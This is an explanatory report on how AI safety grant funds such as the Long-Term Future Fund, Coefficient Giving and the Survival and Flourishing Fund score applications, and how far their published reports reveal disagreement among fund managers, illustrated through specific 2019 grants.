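# Disagreement among AI safety fund managers in published grant decisions

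## Who decides on AI safety grants and what they publish

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The gravest harm would be a global catastrophe, possibly including human extinction, and a few philanthropic funds pay for much of the work on reducing that risk. People at each fund read applications and choose among them, usually with no results to check their judgement against. A list of grants alone doesn't show where they disagreed.

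Three funds have published enough about their decisions for outsiders to examine them. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, many to individuals, until its managers closed it in 2026. Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises rounds of grant recommendations, mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

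The three funders work on very different scales, and the LTFF, whose managers wrote dissent into their public reports, was by far the smallest. By EA Funds' count, it made more than 820 grants in nine years, worth just under $35 million in total. SFF recommended almost exactly that amount in its 2025 round alone. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported a single Coefficient Giving grant of $36 million to the nonprofit Redwood Research.

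### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF belonged to EA Funds, a group of funds inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Donors pooled their money, and fund managers evaluated applications and voted on them. Most managers had other jobs, by design. The fund's departing lead explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the fund relied on people who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research and policy work, and a minority of it on grants.

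The managers made the final decision on merit, but CEA carried the legal and reputational risk. Grants to individuals, companies and work close to politics took up disproportionate time, and the lead came to base what he would consider on what CEA could handle. If an application failed for this reason, outsiders can't infer from that what anyone thought of the project.

For years the fund published payout reports in which managers gave their reasons for each period's grants. EA Funds then replaced the reports with a database. EA Funds called the reports excellent but said they took too long to produce and used too much of managers' time, which it preferred to spend on evaluating applications. Each database entry lists the fund, the grantee, a project summary and the amount, but has no field for managers' reasons or dissents.

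### Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion across all causes, including malaria and farm animals.

Paid staff evaluate the grants. A grant investigator, usually a program officer who specialises in the field, develops the case and then needs approval from senior staff. Toner, in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, described this process while managing it, and in a March 2017 update set out a rule for how far the seniors must agree:

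- For at least 50% of a program officer's grantmaking, senior staff should understand the case and be on board with it.
- Up to 40% may consist of grants that senior staff could imagine supporting if they knew more, though they may not be persuaded.
- Up to 10% may meet neither condition, subject to basic checks for risk to the organisation.

Up to half of an officer's portfolio could go ahead without the full agreement of the people who approved it. The reasoning was that a specialist knows things a committee would need months to learn, and that a small number of decision-makers can back ideas whose merit is hard to demonstrate. This makes disagreement harder to study, because there may be only one well-informed judgement on a given grant.

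Final authority over grants is a little unclear. From mid-2015, most grants came from a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity, and that charity has the legal power to accept or refuse each recommendation. The donors also have a role. Open Philanthropy's chief executive recalled that in the earliest days approval meant an email to Tuna, and wrote that the couple's day-to-day involvement had "ebbed and flowed" since.

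Open Philanthropy once published fairly detailed accounts of why it made each grant and what might go wrong. By March 2017, it wrote at length only about grants that were larger or likely to be more controversial or interesting. Its *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes the later routine, in which the communications team drafted a description of the grant and the reason for it, the investigator approved the text, and the grantee sometimes suggested corrections, with no step for sceptical colleagues to add their views.

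According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, staff produced a page with a brief summary for most grants from 2012 until mid-2025. Each of its funds now has a database instead, which covers the vast majority of its grants, usually with a delay of a few months. Some entries combine similar grants. The organisation omits a few grants because publicity could endanger a grantee or undermine the work.

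### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recruits a different group of evaluators, called Recommenders, for each round. Twelve took part in 2025, with six in the Main Track, three in a freedom track and three in a fairness track. Nine agreed to let SFF publish their names. Each Recommender estimated how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, and the S-Process turned those estimates into grant amounts without a majority vote. According to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, Tallinn decided how much to defer to each Recommender and could adjust the final sums.

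Funding has grown quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists totals of $2.01 million for the last quarter of 2019 and $19.86 million for the main round of 2024. SFF recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, of which about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

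According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications that Recommenders evaluated in past rounds had already received a Speculation Grant, an early payment that one of a group of trusted individuals can approve. Any disagreement among Recommenders is therefore about a pool from which these individuals have already removed many of the applications they considered weaker.

SFF publishes the amounts of its grants but not the reasons for individual ones, whereas the LTFF published written explanations. SFF's 2025 table lists each organisation with the amount recommended by each track, the total and the purpose, which is nearly always "general support". SFF also published recommendations beyond what Tallinn funded, in the hope that other donors would fund them. Recommenders must write "some kind of note" on each proposal they evaluate, according to a comment by someone involved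 in running the process on the launch post of Lightcone Commons, a newer platform built on the same method. The public table doesn't include these notes.

### The LTFF's closure and its successors

On 11 August 2026, EA Funds announced that it was closing the LTFF and launching a successor, the Transformative AI Fund (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). The departing lead gave several reasons for closing the fund and added that other managers might not share all of them.

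One reason was that the field had changed. In 2017 few others made grants in AI safety. By 2026 several funders ran large programmes, and people expected billions of dollars more from employees of AI companies. The lead thought that spending such sums well depended more on noticing important things others had missed than on having enough hours to read applications. He doubted that full-time grantmakers are well placed to notice them, since they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. The managers also had other projects that seemed more valuable to them. The last reason was friction with CEA, which the lead described as a reasonable trade for CEA to make but not one he wanted to make.

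The new fund takes the opposing view and favors full-time staff. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and planned to hire a full-time program officer. Its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The departing lead conceded that dedicated staff help with a stream of small applications, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Neither side compared the results of grants made with and without full-time staff.

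EA Funds chose not to keep the LTFF's name because, in the lead's view, the fund's track record is "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and a new team should earn its own. If he is right, different managers reading the same applications would have chosen noticeably different grants. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, also treats the successor as a new fund in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. The organization had relied on two funds in this area, and both are closing.

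Of the remaining $3.7 million or so, the managers set aside roughly $0.9 million as a seed grant for the new fund and kept control of the other $2.8 million. They planned to spend some of that on existing applicants and most of it through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform started by Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager. Funders on the platform can follow evaluators they trust or choose projects directly, and nobody can veto anyone else's grant. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Lightcone Commons has since announced that the round's grants are decided and issued a report on them.

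The old payout reports have no exact replacement. Lightcone Commons encourages evaluators to explain their rankings but does not require it, and evaluators can share a written explanation with, at most, everyone on the platform except the applicants. Funders can read the arguments there, sometimes as they happen, but the public cannot. The Transformative AI Fund promised quarterly public reports with statistics and "representative write-ups" of some grants. These may be informative, but a fund that chooses which decisions to describe has no particular reason to choose the ones its staff disagreed about.

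### What goes into one decision

Catastrophic-risk relevance means how much a piece of work would lower the chance of a global catastrophe from AI if it succeeded. It doesn't measure how likely the work is to succeed, so a plan with little chance of working can still be highly relevant. Evaluators weigh at least three other things before they decide: whether the applicant can do the work, whether the work needs this fund's money, and whether it could do harm. Toner listed similar questions for investigators about how a grant fits the needs of the field, who else might pay for it, and what the risks are.

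A rough formula keeps these apart:

value of a grant ≈ R × p × m − h

R is relevance, p is the chance that the applicant succeeds, m is the chance that the work would not happen without the grant, and h is the expected harm. The formula helps explain how a vote can mislead, although the funds do not use it to make decisions. Coefficient Giving, for example, finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates less useful for individual grants to reduce catastrophic risks and relies more on qualitative comparison and ranking.

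Suppose two evaluators see no harm in a project and are sure it needs the money, so h is 0 and m is 1. One rates its relevance at 10 on an arbitrary scale and the applicant's chance of success at 10%. The other rates them at 2 and 50%. Both get a value of 1 and vote the same way, despite a fivefold difference on relevance. If they instead agree on a relevance of 4 but still put the chance of success at 10% and 50%, their values are 0.4 and 2. With a funding bar of 1, they vote differently even though they agree on relevance.

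Real grants can reflect a judgement of relevance even less. Toner wrote that when a person or organisation was strong enough, Open Philanthropy did not want to worry too much about whether the idea looked strong, and treated it mostly as evidence that the applicant could use more money. A grant made on those grounds reflects a judgement of the applicant, not the idea. Some grants also have aims other than reducing catastrophic risk. The Transformative AI Fund will consider work on the possible sentience of digital minds, and SFF's fairness track looks for ways to use AI "to empower the disempowered". A low figure from an evaluator with such an aim does not necessarily mean that the project would do little about catastrophic risk.

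### Dissent, reservation and split vote

Published grant records contain several kinds of doubt, and only some of them are disagreements about the decision.

- **Recorded dissent** is a published statement that an evaluator would have decided differently: the fund's report notes that one manager would have turned the course down.
- **A reservation** is a doubt from someone who still supports the grant: a manager who voted for the course writes that its teachers have little experience.
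- **A split vote** is a decision on which evaluators' scores fall on both sides of the line for funding: three managers score the course above the bar and two below it.

The public can't tell that a vote was split unless the fund releases the scores or someone writes up the objection. Counting critical sentences in a report is a poor way to measure how divided the fund's managers were. It can easily overstate disagreement, because a manager who supports a grant but is candid about its weaknesses can sound more critical than one who opposes it and writes little.

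### Agreement and accuracy

If a fund published every score and its evaluators nearly always agreed, the scores would have high inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different judges give the same items the same scores. That agreement would not establish validity, which is whether the scores measure what they are meant to measure. For example, if ten evaluators all believe that a certain method will keep future AI systems safe, they will all rate work on it highly, even if the method turns out to fail.

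When one evaluator rates a project's relevance at 2 out of 10 and another rates it at 9, and both use the scale the same way, at least one of them is wrong. If a fund lets either of them decide alone, its decision can depend on who happened to pick up the application. The average of the two ratings might still be a decent estimate.

It is very hard to check directly whether evaluators judge grants well, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented. Coefficient Giving lists poor feedback among philanthropy's structural weaknesses. More modest outcomes, such as whether a new organisation survived and did good work, offer some evidence. But EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to make up for the rest. An evaluator with excellent judgement could therefore have a long run of failures, while one with poor judgement could get lucky once.

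Agreement is also weaker evidence when the judges are not independent. SFF's Recommenders revise their numbers after talking to one another, so the final figures partly reflect the discussion. The funds also share people. EA Funds acknowledged that its staff had long overlapped with Open Philanthropy's, and that the LTFF's chair had joined Open Philanthropy while still in the post. The two organisations then set out to separate. Lightcone Commons involved several of the same people. Its confirmed evaluators included Habryka and Caleb Parikh from the LTFF, and Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, both SFF Recommenders in 2025. Tallinn and Moskovitz were at the top of its provisional list of funders.

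## How votes become grants and what the reports leave out

The LTFF's managers changed how they combined their opinions at least twice, the first time in the middle of a grant round. In early 2019, five managers considered almost 100 applications and recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. Oliver Habryka described how they chose the grants in the comments on the report the fund published that April (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

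### Two methods in one round

The managers put every application into a spreadsheet with a column for each manager and for two advisers. Each person scored the applications mostly independently, from −5 to +5, with positive scores for good ideas and negative scores for bad ones, and abstained where they had a conflict of interest. The managers then met by video to discuss every application that at least one person liked. Between meetings they interviewed some applicants, contacted references and discussed deeper disagreements one to one, including whether certain causes and approaches were likely to work. Those talks probably addressed the question of relevance more directly than the published writeups do, but no record of them is public.

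Scores changed a good deal as a result. By the end, almost every grant had at least two fairly strong supporters and a total score above 3. A grant can score above 3 despite opposition. For example, scores of 4, 4, 0, −1 and −3 add up to 4.

Some managers were unhappy with this process. Habryka complained that it pushed the group too far towards consensus. Many of the highest-scoring applications were ones that everyone thought were "vaguely a good idea" but that nobody was necessarily excited about.

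In the second half of the month, the managers tried a different method in which each made two lists of proposed grants, one for 15% of the budget and one for 45%. Grants on a manager's 15% list went ahead mostly at that manager's discretion, unless another manager vetoed them. The group then added up the proposals from the 45% lists until the money ran out.

The five managers' discretionary shares alone could have used up 75% of the budget. If the budget was close to the $923,150 that the managers recommended, one manager's 15% came to about $138,000. That would pay for three average grants but not the largest of the round, $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. The five 45% lists totaled 225% of the budget, so the proposals on them had to overlap or compete.

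Despite this large change, the second method added only one grant and dropped one. The managers used its results. Habryka didn't say which two grants changed.

The similarity shows little, because the same people supplied both sets of opinions within a month, and they turned to the second method after their discussions had already changed many of the scores. A grant with two strong supporters also had a good chance of being on somebody's discretionary list. The comparison suggests only that once these managers had talked at length, their method of combining views mattered little. The scores they entered before the first meeting would be much better evidence of how far they disagreed, but the fund never published them.

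### An average and a threshold

By August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had settled on a simpler rule, which it explained in a post for donors. Each application went to one manager, the principal investigator, who assessed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above a threshold.

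The threshold depended on how much money the fund had. It was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 by August. An application with an average score of 2.7 would have passed in July and failed a month later, even if every manager's score stayed the same. Comparing grants across years therefore means comparing decisions made against different standards.

The scores were also less precise than their decimal points make them look. Managers mainly tried to judge whether a grant should clear the threshold, and they scored less carefully when the answer was obvious, so the gap between a 4 and a 5 may mean very little. Each score combined judgments of the project, the applicant and the fit between them, so even a complete set of scores would not measure relevance separately.

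A footnote in the same post does show some disagreement about relevance. To show donors what their money might buy, the fund listed fictional grants it would make at different levels of income, including $4,000 for an expert to spend three weeks with a biosecurity organisation. The fund explained that this grant would be controversial if it had only $100,000 for six months, because some managers and advisers would oppose any spending on biosecurity at that level. With more money, the same people could approve the grant, even though they would still disagree with the others about how biosecurity compares with AI.

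According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF*, some LTFF managers planned to continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund). The ARM Fund's rule is nearly identical to the LTFF's, with a threshold of probably 2.5 to 3. According to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, other managers read the application and the principal investigator's written assessment before they score. This is an efficient way to share what the investigator has learned, but it makes the later scores depend on the first. The initial scores of April 2019 were mostly independent.

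### Two votes with the same average

The following example is invented. Four managers score two projects, A and B, on the fund's scale.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5, 5, 1, −1 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Result with a threshold of 2.0 | Funded | Funded |
| Result with a threshold of 2.9 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Managers who score it above 2.0 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
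| Average if the last manager doesn't score | 3.67 | 2.5 |

Projects A and B both meet the funding threshold of 2.0, but the managers are split on A, with one thinking the grant is a bad idea, while all of them mildly approve of B. Donors can't see this difference from the average scores, and if the fund reports only that it paid for both projects, they don't see the averages either.

The last row matters because only the principal investigator had to score a grant. If the manager who dislikes project A is too busy to score it that week, the project's average rises from 2.5 to 3.67 and passes even the August 2023 threshold. A grant could therefore look uncontroversial because the likely objector never scored it. To interpret an average, a reader would need to know how many managers voted and preferably which ones.

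Under the second method of April 2019, either of A's enthusiasts could have put it in their own 15%, and it would have gone ahead unless someone vetoed it. Nobody is excited enough about B to make it an obvious choice for their 15%, so it would probably have had to compete on the 45% lists. Later managers kept some of this preference for enthusiasm. In the payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues described a general policy of leaning towards a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral.

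### Applications the fund turned down

A payout report covers only the grants a fund made, so it leaves out most of the fund's decisions. From March 2022 to March 2023, the LTFF received 878 applications and funded 263, so a list of its grants omits the other 615, or 70%.

This limits the kind of dissent that such a report can contain. A manager who opposed a successful application may get a sentence in the writeup. Rejected applications have no writeup, so a manager who badly wanted to fund one goes unmentioned. If the fund had considered project A when the threshold was 2.9, two managers would have lost a grant they had given the highest possible score, and the public would never have heard of it. The same is true of any grant that a manager vetoed in 2019.

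Outsiders can't use the published grants to estimate how often managers disagreed about rejected applications. Managers may have agreed quickly about most rejections, since many applications to any fund are plainly unsuitable. But the rejections near the threshold could be at least as contentious as the grants just above it. The public record doesn't include the scores that would settle this.

What the fund did publish about rejections is informal. Asked in April 2019 why so many applications had failed, Habryka gave these reasons:

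- He had no way to assess the applicant without spending time he didn't have.
- The work could have done harm that the applicant hadn't properly considered.
- The project had only a weak connection to effective altruism, and the applicant seemed to have sent the same proposal to many funders.
- He couldn't understand the goals or the plan.
- He expected the plan to fail, often because it was too ambitious for its resources or because the applicant's earlier work wasn't good enough.
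- The applicant had asked for less than the minimum grant of $10,000.

Only one of the reasons for rejection, a weak connection to effective altruism, comes close to a judgement of relevance, and it is a looser test than whether the work would reduce catastrophic risk. The other reasons concern the applicant, the plan, possible harm or the fund's own limits. The list comes from one manager and does not include how often each reason applied, but it is a good reason not to assume that rejected work was judged unimportant.

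The shortage of time mattered most for applicants the managers didn't know. Habryka estimated that if such an applicant proposed work that needed real skill, checking the proposal took at least five extra hours, and often ten. References from people the managers trusted could replace some of that work. He had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees whose grants he wrote up, though for the large majority of applications someone on the team had a mutual contact with the applicant. Some commenters thought this unfair and wanted the managers to spend more hours on strangers' applications. Because strangers took longer to check, the published grants over-represent people whom the managers could assess quickly.

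A few unsuccessful applicants did become known, because the fund suggested they ask for feedback in public. With the founder's permission, Habryka posted his comments on the EA Hotel, which gave people free accommodation in Blackpool while they worked on effective altruist projects. He liked it as a safety net for people taking risks, but thought it more likely to do net harm than most projects he had recommended, although probably not serious harm. He was concerned about press coverage, an unhealthy culture among residents and the lack of a long-term manager.

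The founder replied that the hotel had never sought press coverage and had turned down about 20 media requests. Habryka then added a note saying he now thought his point about the media was mostly false. He had also come to view the project more favorably in the weeks since the round, and said he would probably recommend a grant in a later one. This is only one case, and it became public because the applicant was willing to discuss it, but it shows that a rejection could rest partly on a factual mistake that the applicant could correct once he saw the reasoning.

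In late 2023, when the fund was short of money, it published *Hypothetical grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly rejected*, a list of fictionalised examples of applications close to the threshold. When funding recovered, Zhang and colleagues told donors to read the list as grants that the fund would now narrowly accept. The threshold had fallen because the managers had more money to spend.

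Another list, the Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary*, mixed applications the fund had narrowly accepted with ones it had narrowly rejected. Its nine examples range from $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs to $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting how AI systems behave. Each example describes the project and the applicant's record but includes no score or objection, and the fund didn't say which ones it had accepted. One commenter asked for the verdicts or an explanation of why they were missing.

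These lists help show where the threshold lay. Near it, the fund was choosing among applicants with publications and relevant experience, many of whom sound fundable. The lists can't show whether managers disagreed about these applicants, because an average just below the threshold could come from scores like project A's or project B's.

The August 2023 post described one kind of borderline case in more detail. A student or recent graduate asks for six to twelve months of support for a project that a fairly prominent mentor is excited about, but the LTFF's managers and some of its advisers are not. The disagreement is between the fund and an outside expert, and it concerns the research idea more than the applicant. Linch Zhang thought the median application of this type would have scored slightly below the threshold of 2.5 and just above the earlier one of 2.0, so whether it was funded could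 depend on how much money the LTFF had.

### Grants with no account, or only a supporter's

Some successful applications are missing from the reports as well. In the eleven months to March 2024, 13 grantees, who received $529,819 in total, asked the fund not to report on their grants. Another 25, who received $790,251, asked it to leave out their names. Zhang wrote that anonymity had originally protected people with sensitive personal reasons or, less often, work that might be dangerous to publicise. He suspected that some grantees now asked for it because having their funding sources made public can be annoying. If he is right, there is no strong reason to think the missing grants were especially controversial within the fund, though nobody outside it can check.

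Other recommendations never became Long-Term Future Fund grants because the applicant found money elsewhere or changed plans, so a count of the fund's payments would miss these favourable judgements. The fund's *August 2019* (2019) report lists several. The managers had written up one of them, a further $150,000 for CFAR, on the EA Forum, but not others, such as $10,000 for a researcher whose early deadline had forced a decision before the rest of the round.

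Grant writeups, where they exist, mostly give the case in favour. In April 2019, the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the explanation, if they had time. This made sense because that manager had normally done the most work on the grant, but they were also the least likely to know or press the best argument against it.

The manager most in favour of a grant could also have the closest ties to the applicant. Alex Zhu wrote up a $30,000 grant to Anand Srinivasan. The two had co-founded a software company, which Zhu disclosed in the writeup. Zhu explained why the research seemed promising and said that researchers at another organisation would assess its quality. The writeup doesn't include the other managers' opinions of the idea.

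The managers' writing styles also make disagreement harder to identify. Helen Toner and Matt Wage wrote their April 2019 explanations as "we". "We think positively of" an applicant's past work could mean that all five managers had read it, or that one had and the others went along. Habryka generally wrote as "I" and chose to include his doubts, and his writeups contain many more reservations than his colleagues'. He said he was giving the reasons that had actually persuaded him, even where other arguments would have been easier to defend in public.

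By the 2024 report, Zhang was writing all of the longer accounts. There were seven, and the principal investigator of each grant reviewed the text. Zhang chose grants that seemed interesting and covered a wide range of the fund's work, so they are not a random sample. Some of the accounts set out colleagues' objections, and one describes a vote. For most of the remaining grants, the report has one line, usually taken from the grantee's application.

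### Two recommendations that CEA did not approve

In 2019, after the managers voted, the fund sent its recommendations to CEA, which checked that each grant was practical and fitted its charitable purposes. The fund's forum post from that April lists 23 recommendations worth $923,150. The official page, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), lists 21 grantees and $875,150, because CEA did not approve two of the grants.

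The fund managers recommended $20,000 for Lauren Lee, who wanted to prevent burnout and raise productivity among people working on effective altruism and existential risk. The request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. Lee submitted a revised application, which the managers recommended in the next round. CEA declined this one as "outside the historical scope of the Fund", and a private donor funded the project instead.

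The other grant was $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction novel that teaches scientific reasoning, to medallists at two mathematics olympiads. A private donor funded it before CEA had reached a decision, so CEA did not reject the grant, and the case does not show a disagreement between CEA and the managers.

That leaves Lee's application as the only refusal. CEA objected that the first version broke the rules for individual grants and that the second fell outside what the fund had historically supported. A project can be outside a fund's scope and still be valuable, although scope is partly about relevance, since a fund for the long-term future exists to support work that bears on it. One commenter on the April report drew this distinction when summarising a public objection, writing that people in Lee's position should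 be able to get money, though probably from somewhere else. CEA did not publish an estimate of how much the project would reduce catastrophic risk, and it did not say that the project was dangerous.

Yagudin's application attracted plenty of public criticism, and in this case the managers' reasoning is on record. Habryka asked how the book affects readers, whether olympiad medallists were a good audience and whether the team could deliver. He was enthusiastic about the book and the audience, but his main doubt was about the team, since he didn't know Yagudin and had received no strong endorsement. He recommended the grant anyway, partly because he thought little could go badly wrong. Some critics, by contrast, questioned the book's relevance to a fund concerned with human extinction.

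### The cost of candour

The April 2019 report drew more than 180 comments, some rude. One commenter called it more informative than a typical report from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and warned that the response could end such reports. Habryka had written 14 detailed explanations and now had to defend all of them. Another commenter predicted that people who saw the thread would be less willing to become grantmakers, even less willing to publish their reasons, and least willing to answer questions about them. Grantees might also refuse to let a fund discuss them in public if they expected ridicule.

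Others saw more benefit in the criticism. A prospective applicant argued that grantmakers can't improve without hearing what they got wrong, even when the critic is unfair. Someone else replied that a thread with over 100 comments had plenty of criticism, but too little of it was good. Habryka wanted people to feel free to state a first reaction without turning it into a policy proposal. He later said he had been quite happy with the reception and the discussions had turned out well.

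The reports became less detailed. By the November 2019 report, Habryka and his colleagues no longer had time to write at the earlier length, so he produced a list with short explanations and promised more detail within weeks. He wrote every entry himself, but noted that some represented the team's consensus more than usual. This makes disagreement harder to study, because the explanations are shorter and it is less clear whose opinions they contain.

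Donors to the Long-Term Future Fund saw a need for more openness. In a 2020 survey, they rated their likelihood of recommending the fund at 6.5 on average, a score that *September 2020* (2020), a report by the fund, described as relatively low. Partly in response to feedback from donors and applicants, the managers promised to publish an account of their process and hold a public question session.

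Meanwhile, the fund's workload kept growing. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from February 2021, puts the 2020 workload at three rounds a year with roughly 50 applications in each. The fund received nearly six times as many, 878, in the year to March 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report covers 27 grants worth $1,650,795, more than the fund had spent in all of 2020. At that pace, a report as detailed as the one from April 2019 would have taken up a large part of the managers' working time. By March 2024, the fund was giving detailed accounts of only seven selected grants.

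The managers said they wrote less because they lacked time, which is credible given the growth in applications. Hostile comments may also have contributed, since answering them took hours, but nobody compared reports that were received well with reports that weren't. The commenters' warning is a reasonable prediction, but the fund's history neither confirms nor refutes it.

At least one candid account stayed private for a different reason. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took questions in December, a reader asked for more about a remark Habryka had made in the April 2020 report. The manager who replied promised a proper answer. He wrote what he called a long rant, shared it with colleagues, and then tried to edit it for publication. But the fund kept changing faster than he could revise it, and he eventually gave up and decided to wait until things settled down.

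## Dissent written into Long-Term Future Fund reports

Because a grant's strongest supporter usually wrote it up, managers who disagreed rarely had a place to say so. The clearest exceptions are in the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2019 report. Oliver Habryka had more time to write than the other managers, so he wrote up three grants that they liked more than he did. He told readers that the fund might not have made these grants if he had been the only one deciding.

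The fund gave $36,635 to Chris Chambers, a professor in Cardiff who promotes a new way for journals to accept papers; $75,080 to Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy researcher; and $23,000 to Lynette Bye, a productivity coach. The three grants totaled $134,715, almost a third of the $415,697 the fund paid out in that round.

Habryka's dissent here is mild, since he hedged it with "might". He didn't say he had voted against any of the grants, his scores aren't public, and he found reasons to support all three. He also cautioned that his writeups of these grants were probably less representative of the fund's reasons than his other writeups, so the supporters' reasons are the least certain part of this account.

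He criticized nearly every grant he recommended, but in the same report he warned readers not to judge the round by adding up his criticisms. His overall view of the round was highly positive, although he guessed that it was about 25% less cost-effective than the previous one. These three grants stand out because he said what he might have done if the decision had been his alone.

### Chris Chambers and Lynette Bye

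Chambers wanted to take a break from teaching to work full-time on persuading journals to adopt Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish the results before anyone collects data. The journal can't then reject the paper because the result is dull, and the researchers can't quietly switch to whichever outcome looks best.

Jacob Hilton, who submitted the application, argued for the grant mainly on the grounds of worldview diversification, or spreading money across different views of what matters most. He said better reporting would make science more efficient and improve health, whatever happened with AI. For catastrophic risk, he thought the key question was which technologies would benefit. He quoted a comment that unreliable results are mostly a problem in biomedicine, which helps people defend themselves against disease, and less so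 in the basic biology that could help someone create a weapon. The managers who favoured the grant left no account of their own, so Hilton's argument is the closest available substitute.

Most of Habryka's objections concerned scientific publishing. Chambers hoped to make the format compulsory for all clinical trials, and Habryka thought this could be worse than the existing system. He imagined researchers testing 100 treatments for a disease, each unlikely to work. Under the existing system, obscure journals publish the failures, and a widely read journal publishes a success. If journals had to decide what to publish before seeing results, all 100 trials would look equally unpromising. The leading journals would reject them all, and few people would hear about the treatment that worked.

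He also worried that papers would be badly written, because reviewers would accept them before most of the text existed and could no longer select for clear explanations. He thought the added bureaucracy could make small trials even more expensive. But he expected the format to cover at most 10% to 30% of the top publications in any field, and at that level he thought it would help.

Habryka briefly expressed doubt about the grant's relevance. He was more excited about it in worlds where global catastrophes are less immediate and less likely than he believed, and he thought of it as a hedge. On his usual view of the future, he thought the work helped reduce catastrophic risk, but was not an especially strong way to do so.

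Three months later, Habryka recommended $25,000 for Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, partly because the research would be valuable if catastrophic risks turned out not to be the main problem. He compared this reasoning to the case for the Chambers grant. A manager who thinks a project has little to do with catastrophe can still want to fund it, depending on how much they think the fund should hedge.

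Bye planned more than 600 coaching sessions with about 100 clients over a year, focusing on people in AI safety and at effective altruist organisations. The grant would help her cut the price for some clients from $125 a call to between $10 and $50. Habryka agreed that making such people more productive could do a lot of good, so the case has very little to do with relevance.

He was less sure about Bye as a full-time coach. He thought young people usually lack the work experience to do this job well, and that she met his high bar "but only barely". He also distrusted the testimonials on her website. There were around 60 and none included a negative remark, but he argued that any unbiased sample would have contained some. He preferred the method of another applicant, who had asked people to write to the fund anonymously.

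Better evidence seems to have made a difference in the next round. Habryka recommended $40,000 for Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, a therapist for people working on the future of humanity, whose clients had sent the fund testimonials through an independent channel. He called the testimonials one of the key pieces of evidence for the grant. The therapist and the coach served similar people, so relevance probably doesn't explain much of the difference in his enthusiasm.

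### Jess Whittlestone and the link between short-term and long-term policy

Whittlestone's grant was the largest the fund paid in August 2019, and Habryka's account of it contains his most detailed published argument about relevance. She had asked for a year's salary as a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) in Cambridge. She planned to spend about 30% of her time learning technical machine learning and the rest studying how someone who cares about the long-term effects of AI should work on today's policy issues, a question she thought had received very little rigorous attention.

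Her application described two ways short-term issues could matter in the long run. Some might lead directly to an extreme outcome, as when automated surveillance helps bring about authoritarian rule. Others might weaken a society's ability to deal with other threats, as when disinformation makes it harder to reach collective decisions. She also thought the timing was good, because many countries were developing AI strategies. She planned to start with the general question and then study one issue in depth, possibly the effect of microtargeting on democracy.

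As Habryka understood it, the other managers were excited mainly about Whittlestone herself. She had written dozens of articles for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in its first years and had helped with several conferences, which gave the managers many chances to judge her work. They trusted her judgement but were more hesitant about CFI. If he was right, their support doesn't show that they thought the link between short-term and long-term policy was especially important.

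Habryka read two of her papers. One argued that principles of AI ethics are of little use until someone works out what to do when they conflict, for example when using people's data would improve a service but reduce their privacy. He found this refreshing, but he thought politics and public relations drove much of the debate about AI ethics, and he didn't know how such papers could improve it. He said he could evaluate more conceptual work from her, but probably couldn't recommend grants for work that mainly aimed to influence public conversation.

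That partly reflects Habryka's own limits. A manager who can't tell good public-influence work from bad may treat all of it as having little value, even if some of it is highly relevant. Other managers may have felt more able to judge it, or may have trusted Whittlestone to do so.

The second paper looked at how researchers should release work that could help people make fake images or recordings. Habryka thought it useful but shallow. Both papers drew on bioethics, which alarmed him because he believed ethics boards had become dysfunctional and hostile to doctors. He thought an AI ethics community with a similar relationship to machine learning researchers would be a catastrophe, and he worried that the work might do harm.

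### The argument about Whittlestone's institute

CFI would receive the money and decide whether to keep employing Whittlestone, so Habryka also examined the institute. His discussion of CFI became longer than his account of her work, and he moved it to an addendum. The addendum is mostly a critique of a *Nature* article by Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director, and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who held the same post at CFI's sister organisation, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

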